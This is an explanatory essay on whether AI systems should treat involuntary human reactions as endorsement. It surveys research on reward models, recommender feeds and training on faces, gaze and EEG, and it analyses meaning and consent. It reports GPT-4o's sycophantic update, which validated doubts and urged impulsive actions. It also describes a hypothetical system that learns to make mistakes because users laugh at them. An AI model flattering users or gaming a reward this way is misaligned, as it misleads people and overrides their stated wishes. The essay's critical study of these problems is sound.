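# Should AI systems treat involuntary human reactions as endorsement of their behavior?

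## Reactions, evidence and endorsement

Many AI systems learn from the people who use them. A recommender system, the software that picks the next video or article in a feed, adjusts its picks to what its users watch and click. Developers train chatbots on people's judgments of the chatbots' answers. People give some of this feedback on purpose, as when they rate a film or press a thumbs-up button. They give much of it without meaning to, through a smile, a glance, a pause over an item or a change in the brain's electrical activity. Engineers collect these reactions because they are plentiful and require no effort from the user, and they train systems to do more of whatever came before the favorable ones. Endorsement is deliberate approval of something under a description the person understands. Whether engineers should train systems this way depends on whether a reaction has the same authority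 as endorsement or is only a clue to what the person feels and wants.

Suppose a woman is scrolling through short videos on her phone and sees a clip of someone making a cruel joke about a stranger. She laughs and stays on the clip for forty seconds before swiping it away. When a friend asks her about it later, she says she doesn't want to see any more like it. If the app logged the forty seconds and the phone's camera caught the laugh, what should the designers have the feed infer and do next?

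### How reward turns a signal into behavior

The choice of signal matters because it shapes what these systems learn to do. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, and after much trial and error it learns to heat the room when the room is cold. The thermostat learned this rule from the reward someone chose, without anyone programming the rule itself.

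No sensor like a thermometer can supply the reward for a chatbot or a video feed. Chatbot developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how good a person would judge an output to be, and use its prediction as the reward. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an equivalent for reactions called a reaction mapping, a learned function from recorded reactions to quantities such as reward. If the mapping scores laughter as good, a cruel joke that makes a woman laugh earns a high reward, and the system gives her more cruel jokes. This can happen without anyone deciding that she approves of them.

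Even deliberate feedback, such as a thumbs-up, can be unsafe to maximize. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that was trained with an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it four days after the release started.

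### Degrees of control

Engineers distinguish between explicit and implicit feedback. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes explicit feedback as what users provide "intentionally and directly" to express a preference, such as star ratings, likes and thumbs up or down. Implicit feedback is any signal that engineers take from a person's behavior or body and that the person did not intend as an instruction or rating. Older examples include clicks, viewing and purchases, and newer ones include signals from faces, gaze and brain activity. A survey, *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), describes such signals as abundant but "only indirect evidence of preference."

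Involuntary reactions are attractive as evidence because they are plentiful. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate that only 1–3% of chatbot users ever press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They recorded the mouse movements and, through a webcam, the gaze of 59 paid workers who were reading chatbot answers. A reward model with access to these recordings predicted which of two answers the reader preferred 64% of the time, against 55% for a model that had only the text. Although 64% is not far above chance, the readers did nothing extra to supply the signal apart from calibrating the webcam.

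People have very different amounts of control over the signals classed as implicit, and the least over pupil size and brain activity. According to Mathôt's 2018 review, *Pupillometry*, pupils narrow in bright light and when the eyes focus on something near, and widen with arousal and mental effort. People do not normally choose these changes, and none of them is specific to liking. The woman's pupils might widen because the joke amused her, because it shocked her, or because the clip was dimly lit. Some engineers consider the lack of control an advantage. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) train a simulated robot arm on error-related potentials, the brain's electrical response to seeing something go wrong. They find this signal attractive as a reward because it is "automatically and involuntarily generated."

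People can learn some control even over their pupils. In *Self-regulating arousal via pupil-based biofeedback*, Meissner, Bächinger and colleagues (2023) trained people with live feedback on their pupils until they could change their level of arousal at will. In a later experiment, reported in *Pupil-based arousal self-regulation*, trained participants widened and narrowed their pupils on purpose while listening to unpleasant sounds.

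Spontaneous expressions such as the woman's laugh rank a little higher. People can sometimes suppress a laugh, and they can produce one deliberately, though apparently by using different parts of the brain. *Perception of group membership from spontaneous and volitional laughter* attributes spontaneous laughter to an evolutionarily old system in the midline of the brain that needs little voluntary control, and deliberate laughter to regions of the motor cortex that are also used for speech. Listeners have trouble telling the two apart, so a laugh recorded on camera is not necessarily involuntary. *Laughter and culture* describes a study in which 884 people around the world heard 36 laughs, half of them spontaneous, and sorted real from fake with 56–69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

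Dwell time, here the woman's forty seconds, is only partly involuntary, since she could have swiped away at any moment. But she never chose to start the clip, because these feeds play each video automatically. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) gives this as the reason clicks have become a misleading measure of satisfaction on short-video platforms, where engineers use watch time instead. Her forty seconds may reflect some choice, some habit, and some of the involuntary attention that drivers give a car crash. A long dwell can also mean that a person is confused, as *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Koutroumpas, Segura and colleagues, 2025) points out. It discusses recording brain activity to resolve this ambiguity, but people control their brain activity even less than their dwell time.

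A quick click is a choice, though it takes little thought and may be a slip of the finger. A rating that a person gives after watching the whole clip and thinking about it ranks highest. This ranking does not match the engineers' division of feedback into implicit and explicit. Buying a coat usually takes more thought than liking a photograph of one, but engineers count the purchase as implicit and the like as explicit.

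### Three claims about a laugh

Three claims about the woman's laugh are easily confused. The first is that it shows a state, her amusement. The second is that it shows a preference, her wish for more clips like this one. The third is that it authorizes the system to keep showing them.

The claim about her state is the safest of the three, but it still depends on context. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. Context alone is not enough to support the claim about her preference, because people are often amused by things they do not want more of. They may dislike the joke or dislike finding it funny.

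Something like her case appears in real data. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) studied a month of 2022 records from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, for 7,601 users who had flagged at least one video by pressing "Do not recommend" or "Report." The share of a video that these users watched had the same distribution for flagged and unflagged videos, so watch time alone would not have identified the clips they said they did not want. Flags were also rare, and about 60% of these users flagged at most one in every thousand videos they saw. Flagging takes several taps, and some people may keep watching while they decide, so part of the time on a flagged video may come from the flagging itself. That would help explain the long viewing times, but it would not make them a better guide to what the viewer wants.

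Engineers know that raw watch time needs correcting. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation*, who work at ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, model the time a user spends on a video as a sum:

S = C + P + ε

Here S is the observed watch time, C is the effect of confounders such as the video's length, its popularity and the user's habits, P is the user's genuine preference for the video, and ε is noise. The method removes C by comparing the woman's forty seconds with the times of everyone else who saw the clip, and with her own times on other clips of similar length. It keeps only her rank in each comparison. If she stayed at least as long as 90% of the clip's viewers, she scores 0.9 on the first. This stops long videos from scoring higher just because they are long, but whatever remains after the correction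 counts as preference or noise. The equation has no term for attention that a person gave but would rather not have given, which is what the woman reports.

Better measurement would not establish the claim about authority, which differs in kind from the other two. Someone may know that his neighbor would be glad to have her hedge cut and still have no right to cut it before she says so. A feed has to show something next, and people don't ask permission before telling a joke, which seems to justify showing a single clip without asking. This argument is much less convincing for a standing policy of sending a user cruel jokes after she has said she wants none.

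### Meaning something and giving something away

The philosopher Grice's distinction between two senses of "means" fits this gap. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) calls the first sense natural meaning and gives the example of measles. It is contradictory to say that a patient's spots meant measles but that the patient did not have measles, and nobody means anything by the spots. Three rings on the bell of a bus can mean that the bus is full even when it isn't, because the conductor means something by them and may be mistaken.

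On Grice's account, a person means something by an act only if they intend it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. He contrasts this with a child who feels faint and lets its mother see how pale it is, hoping she will help. The child has openly let her know something but has not told her anything, because she would worry about the pallor whether or not she noticed that the child wanted her to see it. A spontaneous frown is a natural sign of displeasure. A person can also frown deliberately to convey displeasure, but this works only if the onlooker recognizes that intention.

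The woman's laugh, like the spontaneous frown, is a natural sign, and she meant nothing by it. Her later statement is more like the bell because she was telling somebody what she wants, though she could be insincere or wrong about herself.

Suppose she works out how the feed operates and lingers on gardening clips on purpose, to get more of them. By Grice's test, she still has not told the feed anything, because the system responds only to dwell time and would respond the same way if she had put the phone down and gone to make tea. A "not interested" button is closer to the bell, since the people who design it and the people who press it share an understanding of what pressing it is for.

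In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, the sociologist Goffman distinguished the expressions a person gives, chiefly in words, from those a person gives off, which other people read as symptoms. On the Shetland island where he did fieldwork, a crofter's wife would listen to a guest's polite praise of her cooking while watching how fast he lifted his fork and how eagerly he chewed. The example supports reading reactions, since a guest has a motive to flatter the cook and appetite is harder to fake than a compliment. But the crofter's wife was checking how he felt about the food, and would presumably still have asked him whether he wanted another plate.

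Goffman thought that the distinction between the expressions people give and those they give off had "only initial validity," because people learn to manage what they give off. In his example, islanders enjoyed watching a visitor walk up to the cottage and put on a sociable face just before the door. Some visitors realized they were being watched and put the face on much earlier. A person who knows that a camera is scoring her smiles can also smile deliberately, and her smiles are then no longer the unguarded reactions that were worth recording.

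### Four positions

The designers could decide that reactions count as endorsement in their own right. The woman laughed before she had time to consider how laughing at cruelty would look, so on this view the laugh shows her honest opinion and her later statement is an edited version of it. The assumption of revealed preference, that what people choose or do shows what they want, supports this view. A company can act on the view without believing it by making watch time the feed's only reward, so that only the forty seconds of viewing count.

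Designers could instead treat reactions only as evidence. A user's laugh at a clip then makes it more likely that she was amused, and perhaps slightly more likely that she would like another such clip, but her explicit statements determine what the system may do. Cui and colleagues similarly describe reactions as containing information about how well a person thinks a robot is doing, and present them as a complement to deliberate teaching. This position is hardest to apply when the user never makes a statement and designers have only her reactions.

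One compromise would count reactions as objections but not as permission. A wince or a fast swipe would be enough to make the system stop or ask, but no amount of laughter would entitle it to continue against a user's stated wishes. The argument for this rule is that stopping too early does little harm, since the user misses only one clip. But negative reactions are no easier to read than positive ones. A skip may reflect disinterest, inattention or circumstances, according to *Beyond Positive Signals* (2026), while explicit dislikes take deliberate effort and are scarce. In the woman's case, the rule would keep her laugh from counting as permission, but because she did not wince, the designers would get no warning until she spoke.

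Finally, they could decline to use reactions at all. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) already recommends a partial version of this, advising designers not to base recommendations on implicit feedback about private or sensitive topics. It also warns that implicit feedback tends to reinforce what people already do, which can improve their experience in the short term but may worsen it in the long term. Under a complete ban, the app would not use a camera to read the woman's reactions. But the feed would then learn only from the small minority who press buttons, and it would miss her opinion of the clip, which she shared only with a friend.

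## How AI systems are trained on faces, gaze and brain signals

To train a system on people's reactions, an engineer has to turn each reaction into a number. She first uses a webcam, an eye tracker or sensors on the head to record people while they watch or use the system. Software then extracts features from the recording, such as how far the corners of the mouth have risen or how long the eyes rested on a picture. Finally, a reaction mapping converts these features into the reward she uses to train the system.

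A system learns to interpret recordings of faces from examples that somebody has already labeled as accompanying something good or something bad. These labels determine what the system takes a reaction to mean. In most published studies, they come from ratings that people gave deliberately or from a goal that researchers paid them to care about.

### Paid observers and a bad driver

In 2020, Cui and colleagues collected their labels from people who had money at stake in a simple game. A cartoon bus drives around an eight-by-eight grid, earning 6 points for picking up a passenger and losing 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, each watched the bus drive itself for three sessions. Each person started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 a session to lease the bus, and won or lost a dollar for every point. The researchers told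 participants only that their reactions were being recorded "for research purposes."

The researchers deliberately made the bus drive badly. It headed for one kind of target at a time (passengers, roadblocks or parked cars) and chose a new kind at random after each pickup or collision. This let them record disappointed faces as well as pleased ones.

The program OpenFace measured the position of the viewer's head and the activity of the facial muscles in each video frame, 30 times a second. Nods and head shakes are rhythmic, so the researchers also calculated how quickly the head was moving back and forth. They gave a neural network the measurements from a short stretch of video beginning at each event, and trained it to output the probability of each value the event could have had (+6, −1 or −5). The network received no information about the game, so the researchers could later try it on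 a different task.

One face is weak evidence, so the method combines many. Suppose the system doesn't know what passengers, roadblocks and parked cars are worth. There are six ways to assign the three values to the three objects, and it begins by treating all six as equally likely. After each event it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) P(m)

Here m is one of the six assignments, q is the event and x is the viewer's reaction. Suppose the bus hits a parked car, and from the viewer's face the network estimates a 60% chance that the event was worth −5, a 30% chance that it was worth −1 and a 10% chance that it was worth +6. The system multiplies the probability of each assignment in which hitting a parked car is worth −5 by 0.6, −1 by 0.3 and +6 by 0.1, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At the end of a session, it takes the most probable assignment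 as its estimate of what the viewer wants.

The researchers scored these estimates with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for an entirely correct ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guesses. Six of them first tried the task, watching the faces next to a version of the game in which colored patches hid the objects. They averaged 0.21, with individual scores from −0.18 to 0.57, so the task is hard for people too. The network did better than guessing on sessions held out of its training (p = 0.0024), but those sessions came from the same 17 people whose faces it had learned from.

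The next test ran live with ten new people. As each person watched, the bus updated its estimate of the rewards and drove accordingly. It earned more than a randomly driving bus for nine of the ten viewers, and for seven, its final estimate favored a reward assignment that leads to the best possible driving. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers recruited friends, ran the sessions in their homes and paid nobody. They suspect that the lack of payment made the results worse, which is plausible because the network had learned from the faces of people with money at stake.

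Finally, they tried the network on a robot arm. Fourteen of the original participants watched the arm sort objects. They earned $2 for every can it put in the recycling bin and lost $1 for anything else. The network, which had trained only on the bus game, scored how positive each viewer's face looked during a run. The researchers averaged the scores across viewers and used them to rank eight different runs. This ranking correlated with the true one (tau = 0.70, p = 0.034). Some of what the network had learned therefore applies to success and failure in general, at least for the same people with the same kind of financial stake.

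The labels in this study came from the rules of the game, and nobody asked the viewers whether they approved of the driving. The labeling relied on the assumption that a person who loses five dollars in a crash dislikes the crash. That is a safe assumption when viewers have money at stake. But someone with nothing to lose might enjoy watching the bus hit parked cars, and the network would count her delight as evidence that crashes are desirable.

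Two of the researchers labeled the viewers' expressions by hand and compared their timing with events in the game. Frowns tended to begin about a second and a half after bad events, and nods about as long after good ones. Smiles were common but followed neither kind of event reliably. Several earlier systems had counted every smile as positive feedback. A network trained on outcomes can learn to ignore smiles where they are uninformative, but a designer who decides in advance what a smile means has no way to notice the mistake.

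### Sketches that make people smile

An earlier experiment shows how a few ratings can determine how many facial expressions are interpreted. In *Learning via social awareness* (2018), Jaques, McCleary and colleagues used people's facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws cats, crabs, rhinoceroses and other things in simple pen strokes. It makes each drawing from a list of 128 numbers, so changing the numbers changes the drawing.

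To choose which expressions to aim for, the researchers first showed 30 sketches to seven users, asked them to rate the quality and recorded their faces by webcam. Ratings correlated positively with contentment (0.58) and amusement (0.55), and negatively with concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41), both of which involve frowning.

After this pilot, a web app collected training data by showing 334 sketches to 28 users, who did not rate them. Software measured how strongly each facial expression appeared compared with the user's usual face. One network learned to predict these reactions from the 128 numbers that represent a sketch. A second network learned to adjust those numbers to raise the predicted amusement and contentment and lower the predicted concentration and sadness.

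The retraining worked fairly well. In a blind comparison, 79 users preferred the retrained model's sketches 2,843 times and the original model's 1,770 times, so the retrained model won about 62% of the time. In a separate test, the retrained model's sketches produced more amusement and less sadness on the faces of 76 users. Contentment and concentration also moved in the intended directions, but by too little to rule out chance.

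Some of the individual reactions were badly misleading. One user smiled broadly at a drawing that was no better than a scribble. Jaques and colleagues noticed that people smiled at the idea of a computer making drawings, and at their own faces in the webcam window. Users also looked sadder the more sketches they had seen. The retrained model's cats had larger, smiling faces, so people may have been smiling back at them without thinking they were well drawn, although the raters liked the results too.

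The researchers know that their method improved the sketches because they collected ratings before and after using it. Based on ratings from seven people, they counted a look of concentration against a sketch, although a viewer might also concentrate on a drawing that rewards a closer look. Ratings from 79 other people then confirmed that facial expressions had been a decent guide to quality. Without this second set of ratings, the researchers would have shown only that the model had learned to make people smile.

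### Predicting a choice from the eyes and the mouse

For gaze and mouse movements, the training label is usually a choice the person makes moments later. The workers who read chatbot answers for Chang and colleagues also stated which of two answers they preferred. The reward model's 64% accuracy is how often it matched those stated preferences.

The model is a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. Its most useful inputs included how far down an answer the person had read and how long they had spent on it, because people tend to finish an answer they like. Accuracy fell from 64% to 63% without the gaze data and to 61% without the mouse data. The mouse data helped most with long answers, which the workers had to scroll through. It was more useful than the gaze data but also less involuntary, since people scroll on purpose, though not to rate anything.

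Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. Their method, direct preference optimization, takes pairs of answers and makes the model more likely to write the preferred answer and less likely to write the other. Another language model graded the results from 1 to 10. The average grade rose by 0.11 points after training on the workers' stated preferences, and by 0.35 after training on preferences that the forest had predicted from the text and mouse data. Adding gaze data made the predictions more accurate but cut the gain to 0.19. The researchers suspect that the models picked up noise from the webcam's gaze estimates.

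The forest had learned about preference only from the workers' statements, yet its predictions were better training material than the statements themselves. This challenges the view that a reaction can be no better than its label. The researchers attribute the result to the degrees of confidence that came with the predictions. Their training method gave more weight to confident predictions, but they used a version that weighted all the workers' statements equally, since those had no confidence attached. The comparison therefore changed both the labels and the training method. Because the forest learned from hundreds of choices, it may also have corrected for careless clicks by individual workers. If either explanation is right, the mouse data helped to clean up a set of deliberate judgments and did not reveal a preference that the workers had failed to express.

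Eye movements are also informative about confidence. *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people as they chose between pairs of AI-generated images, 60 pairs each. Participants divided their gaze about evenly between the images until roughly a second before pressing a key, then shifted toward the one they were about to choose. By the time of the key press, they were looking at it about 80% of the time. The last place a person looked predicted the choice with 76% accuracy, and the rest of the gaze data alone predicted it with 68% accuracy.

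Looking time, which recommender engineers rely on heavily, was consistently but only slightly longer for the image participants chose, averaging 2.30 seconds for that image and 2.13 for the other. Participants switched between the images more often when they were unsure, and the number of switches distinguished confident choices from doubtful ones 66% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common answer. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest using gaze to identify less reliable judgments in training data. The person's choice would remain the label, and gaze would only indicate how much weight to give it.

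### Brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used EEG to steer image generators. They want to help people who cannot easily speak or type, such as those with the motor neuron disease ALS.

Ten healthy participants wore a cap with 64 electrodes and each looked at 130 AI-generated images, shown with the text prompts used to make them. They pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied with each image, then rated it again. The researchers threw out every trial in which the two ratings disagreed. Their best decoder used brain activity from about two seconds before the button press and told "satisfied" from "unsatisfied" with 81% accuracy. That figure therefore applies only to trials in which people's opinion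 of the image was consistent.

The researchers then put the decoder in a loop. If it estimated that the viewer was less than 50% likely to be satisfied with an image, a language model criticized the image and rewrote the prompt, and the generator tried again. With OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator, the share of images that participants found satisfactory rose from 65% to 92%. But this compares final images with first attempts, so it doesn't separate the effect of the brain signal from the effect of extra tries. The signal also didn't show what the viewer wanted changed, so the language model had to infer that from the prompt and the image.

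Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, used EEG to train a language model. They took existing recordings of 12 people who had read 400 sentences from movie reviews and tried to judge whether each was positive, negative or neutral. The sentences already had sentiment labels from an older dataset. Harada and Oseki paired the sentences and counted a positive one as "preferred" to any neutral or negative one. A decoder that had only the text picked the "preferred" sentence 79.3% of the time. Adding the EEG raised this to 82.9%, while adding random noise instead lowered it to 75.4%, so the brain data contributed something.

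GPT-2, an old and small language model, wrote more positive reviews after being trained on the decoded preferences. It did about as well as a version trained on people's ratings of the same sentences. When given the beginning of a hostile review in which the reviewer asked whether anyone really needed a 77-minute film on its subject, the model answered "Absolutely!" and praised the film.

In this study, positive sentences count as preferred ones, but none of the 12 readers said which sentences they preferred. Many people enjoy a witty attack on a bad film more than a bland recommendation, yet the labels would count them as preferring the recommendation. The decoder learned to detect whether a sentence was positive, relying mostly on the text. The researchers chose the task because it is a standard benchmark, and it is a reasonable way to test whether EEG can feed into this kind of training,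 but it provides very little evidence of what the readers wanted.

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), in which a headband shines infrared light through the forehead to track blood flow in the front of the brain. The 25 participants watched or controlled a robot arm, a simulated lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. In the watching sessions, the researchers made an automated player start failing at random moments. They labeled each stretch of brain data by how well the player was doing at the time, so here too the viewers' opinions played no part in the labels.

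They measured success with the F1 score, which falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms. Their models averaged 67% at telling good play from bad, where chance would give 50%, and 46% at telling good, mediocre and terrible play apart, where chance would give 33%. These averages are for people whose data the models had been trained on. On new people, the scores for telling good play from bad were about chance, ranging from 44% to 54% depending on the task. Further training on a fifth of the new person's data raised them to between 52% and 57%.

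Some participants described watching the lander and the bird as "boring." Whenever the lander crashed, viewers received the same label regardless of whether they felt bored, anxious or amused. Santaniello and colleagues present the work as a first step toward training systems on brain signals, but did not train one. Their results suggest that such a system would need separate calibration for every user.

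*Neuroadaptive Haptics* (Gehrke, Koselevs and colleagues, 2025) directly compared training on brain signals with training on ratings. Participants handled virtual objects while a learning system adjusted the sensations of touch. The system's reward came from participants' ratings in one condition and from a decoder reading their EEG in the other. In the preprint, Gehrke and colleagues reported that the system's performance was "comparable across feedback sources." In the journal version, published a few months later, they were more cautious and described the system's behavior as unstable, probably because it had too few interactions to learn from. Two methods can easily look comparable when neither produces stable behavior. Gehrke and colleagues also mentioned drift in the ratings, so even deliberate answers are not a fixed standard.

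### What follows from borrowed labels

In the studies of sketches, chatbot answers and generated images, reactions got their meaning from what people said or chose, and in the bus game from a goal that the researchers made explicit by paying for it. The claim that reactions get their meaning from something deliberate therefore holds in most of these cases. It fails for the movie reviews and the lunar lander, where the participants expressed no preference and the researchers supplied their own standard. This is a weaker basis for inferring a preference, because the viewers had no chance to disagree with the standard.

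Even in those two studies, the people wearing the sensors had been given something to judge. The readers were working out the sentiment of each sentence, and the researchers asked the people watching the games to reflect on how well the player was doing. The participants in the two image studies had also been asked to make a judgment. Zhang and colleagues argue that their signal comes from an evaluation in the front of the brain and not from preparing to press a button. If they are right, the signal is an involuntary trace of a deliberate judgment. Someone scrolling through videos at home may not be making any such judgment, so the signal that a decoder detects in the laboratory could be absent.

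Using button presses as labels also limits what a decoder's accuracy can show. When the image decoder and the button press disagreed, which happened in about a fifth of the trials, the researchers counted the decoder as wrong. In some of those trials, the participant may have been disappointed but pressed "satisfied" out of politeness or haste. The researchers can't tell, because they treated the button press as the truth. So an accuracy of 81%, or even 99%, doesn't support the view that reactions reveal a truer preference than deliberate answers do. To support it, researchers would need a third measure, such as asking people a week later which images they were glad to have and checking whether the brain signal or the button press had predicted this better.

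How a mapping was trained also affects how much authority its output should have. A mapping trained on ratings predicts ratings. Those predictions are useful when there is no actual rating, which is usually the case with chatbots because so few users ever press a feedback button. But if a system predicts from camera footage that a woman will approve of a video, and she then says that she doesn't, the prediction was wrong. The designers shouldn't weigh it against her answer as if it were a second opinion of hers.

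A reasonable objection is that reaction mappings may eventually be used to correct the source that first gave them meaning, as happened with thermometers. People once judged heat by touch, and presumably trusted the first thermometers only because the readings roughly agreed with what they felt. Today a parent who thinks a child feels cool will believe a thermometer that shows a fever.

But people came to trust thermometers because their readings matched and they worked the same way on everyone. Reaction mappings are far less consistent. The fNIRS models were nearly useless on new people, and smiles went with high ratings in the sketching study but weren't clearly linked to anything in the bus game. The child's temperature also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. The two sides of this debate disagree about whether the same is true of a person's preferences, so that her considered opinion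 of them could be wrong.

The labels needed to calibrate a brain interface are also hardest to get from the people who might gain the most from one, such as those who can't speak or press a button. Engineers could train the decoder on other people's ratings, but the fNIRS results suggest that it may not transfer to a new user. Zhang and colleagues tested only healthy participants. A user who can answer yes or no more slowly, such as by moving her eyes, could provide a few labels, and the decoder would then save her effort without replacing her answers.

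### Rewarding the expression itself

A company can do without labels by deciding that certain expressions are good and training its system to elicit them from users. Hume AI, which makes voice interfaces, has described its aim as optimizing for positive expressions, and calls its approach "reinforcement learning from human expression." The name adapts "reinforcement learning from human feedback," the usual method of training chatbots, which uses people's judgments rather than their expressions.

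Taken literally, this aim makes the expression itself the goal, whereas the academic studies mostly used it as a clue. The difference matters when users sound happy but aren't satisfied. If users laugh at a voice assistant's mistakes, a model trained on their ratings could learn that this kind of laughter goes with low scores, but a system rewarded for positive expression would learn to make mistakes. A company can guard against this by regularly checking whether users who sound happy also say they are satisfied, as Jaques and colleagues did with their sketches, but then it is relying on ratings again.

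A recent proposal for adding brain data to chatbot training makes the same choice visible in a formula. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests recording the brain activity of the people who rate a model's answers. The model would then learn to maximize the following quantity:

J = E[ r(x, y) + α B(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

E is the average over many prompts x and answers y. The first term, r, is the ordinary reward model's prediction of how people would rate the answer. B is computed from activity in brain regions that respond to value, which researchers could measure or predict with another model. The last term, standard in chatbot training, penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. The weights α and β determine how much the second and third terms count.

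Suppose a rater gives one answer 0.8 and another 0.6, while her brain signal is 0.2 for the first and 0.7 for the second. If α is 0.5 and the last term is ignored, the first answer scores 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9 and the second scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.95. Training will then favor the second answer, even though she rated the first higher. With α at 0.3, the first answer would win by 0.86 to 0.81. The engineer who picks α therefore determines how far her brain signal can outweigh her rating.

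Donoso describes the brain signal as a complement to ratings, not a replacement. The paper is theoretical and does not test its formula experimentally. It cites the EEG work on image generation as possible early evidence, but that work used the signal to decide when to try again, without changing the models, so it did not test whether adding B to the reward makes a model better.

The same paper lists gentler options. Engineers could use brain signals that indicate a rater's confidence to give some ratings more weight than others, much as they might use gaze to flag doubtful choices. A rater's hesitation could then make her answer count for less but couldn't reverse it. Engineers could also train the reward model to predict brain signals alongside ratings, in the hope of making it more robust.

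One argument for going further is that brain data is most worth its cost when it contains information that behavior can't provide, a condition Donoso takes from earlier work. If ratings already contain everything in the brain signal, there is little reason to pay for the scanner. If the signal contains something that ratings leave out, engineers can't use ratings to check what it means. It might be a value that the rater couldn't put into words, or a passing temptation that she noticed and rejected before she answered.

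## What a reaction shows about feeling and preference

To conclude from the woman's laugh that she wants more cruel jokes, a system has to infer that the clip amused her and then that she wants more of what amused her. Psychologists have argued for a century about the first step, inferring feelings from expressions. The second can fail even when the system reads the feeling correctly.

### From an expression to a feeling

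Many psychologists hold that certain emotions have typical expressions, such as a smile for happiness, a scowl for anger and a wide-eyed gasp for fear. They accept that expressions vary, but think they vary around an evolved pattern, so a face is usually a fair guide to the feeling behind it.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, a leading critic of this view, argues in *Context Reconsidered* (2022) that a facial movement has no emotional meaning of its own and gets its meaning only from context. Her example is a photograph of Serena Williams, who seems to be screaming in terror but has just beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 U.S. Open.

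Most of the evidence for typical expressions comes from experiments in which people look at a photograph of a posed face and pick an emotion from a short list. Western participants choose the expected word about 85% of the time, and people in cultures less similar to the United States about 72% of the time. Barrett thinks the list produces much of this agreement, because someone looking at a scowl can't answer "confusion" or "gastric discomfort." When participants can answer freely, they also see sadness, concentration or hunger in a scowl. In one study she cites, American children learned to match an invented expression, a face puffed up like a blowfish, with the made-up word "pax," and did about as well with it as with the supposedly universal faces.

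These experiments test how people interpret posed faces, but a designer who points a camera at users needs to know what faces people make when they actually feel something. Barrett and her colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings in 2019, and in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* she put the share of angry people who scowl at about 25%. She has since raised the figure to about 35%, which also appears in her and her colleagues' 2026 paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, according to a Ukrainian news summary, InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026).

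The higher figure comes from *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of earlier experiments. That figure includes partial scowls, and complete textbook expressions were rarer. By Barrett's count, 87% of almost 4,000 participants did not show the full expression for the emotion being studied. Durán and Fernández-Dols also compared how strongly people said they felt an emotion with how strongly the expected expression appeared on their faces, and found an average correlation of 0.30. They concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

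Defenders of the view that emotions have typical expressions draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) point out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology. They also object that the main analysis of happiness left out studies of amusement, and argue that a fuller set of studies would have strengthened the result. Barrett replies that even an effect well above chance can leave plenty of room for mistakes about what one person is feeling.

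Both sides are partly right because they answer different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that facial expressions and feelings are connected, but it accounts for only about 9% of the variation in intensity. A company that showed two clips to thousands of people could probably learn from their faces which clip was funnier. It would learn much less about whether this particular woman was amused, which is what a personalized feed has to estimate.

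Machine learning has not settled the dispute. Barrett describes a project in which English-speaking raters in India labeled 186,744 short YouTube clips with emotion words. Researchers then used a network trained on those labels to look for the same expressions in over six million videos. Nobody knew what the people in the videos felt. InternetUA reports that the 2026 paper raises a more general objection, that the models on both sides reproduced assumptions researchers had built into them. In an early example from 2005, emotion-recognition software rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026).

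The complaint is weaker against studies that ask people how they feel. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) covers 45,231 recordings of people reacting to videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. The researchers found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished between the experiences people reported. This is probably the best evidence that spontaneous expressions carry detailed information about feelings. But the patterns again appeared across a very large number of recordings, and the researchers needed people's own reports to find them.

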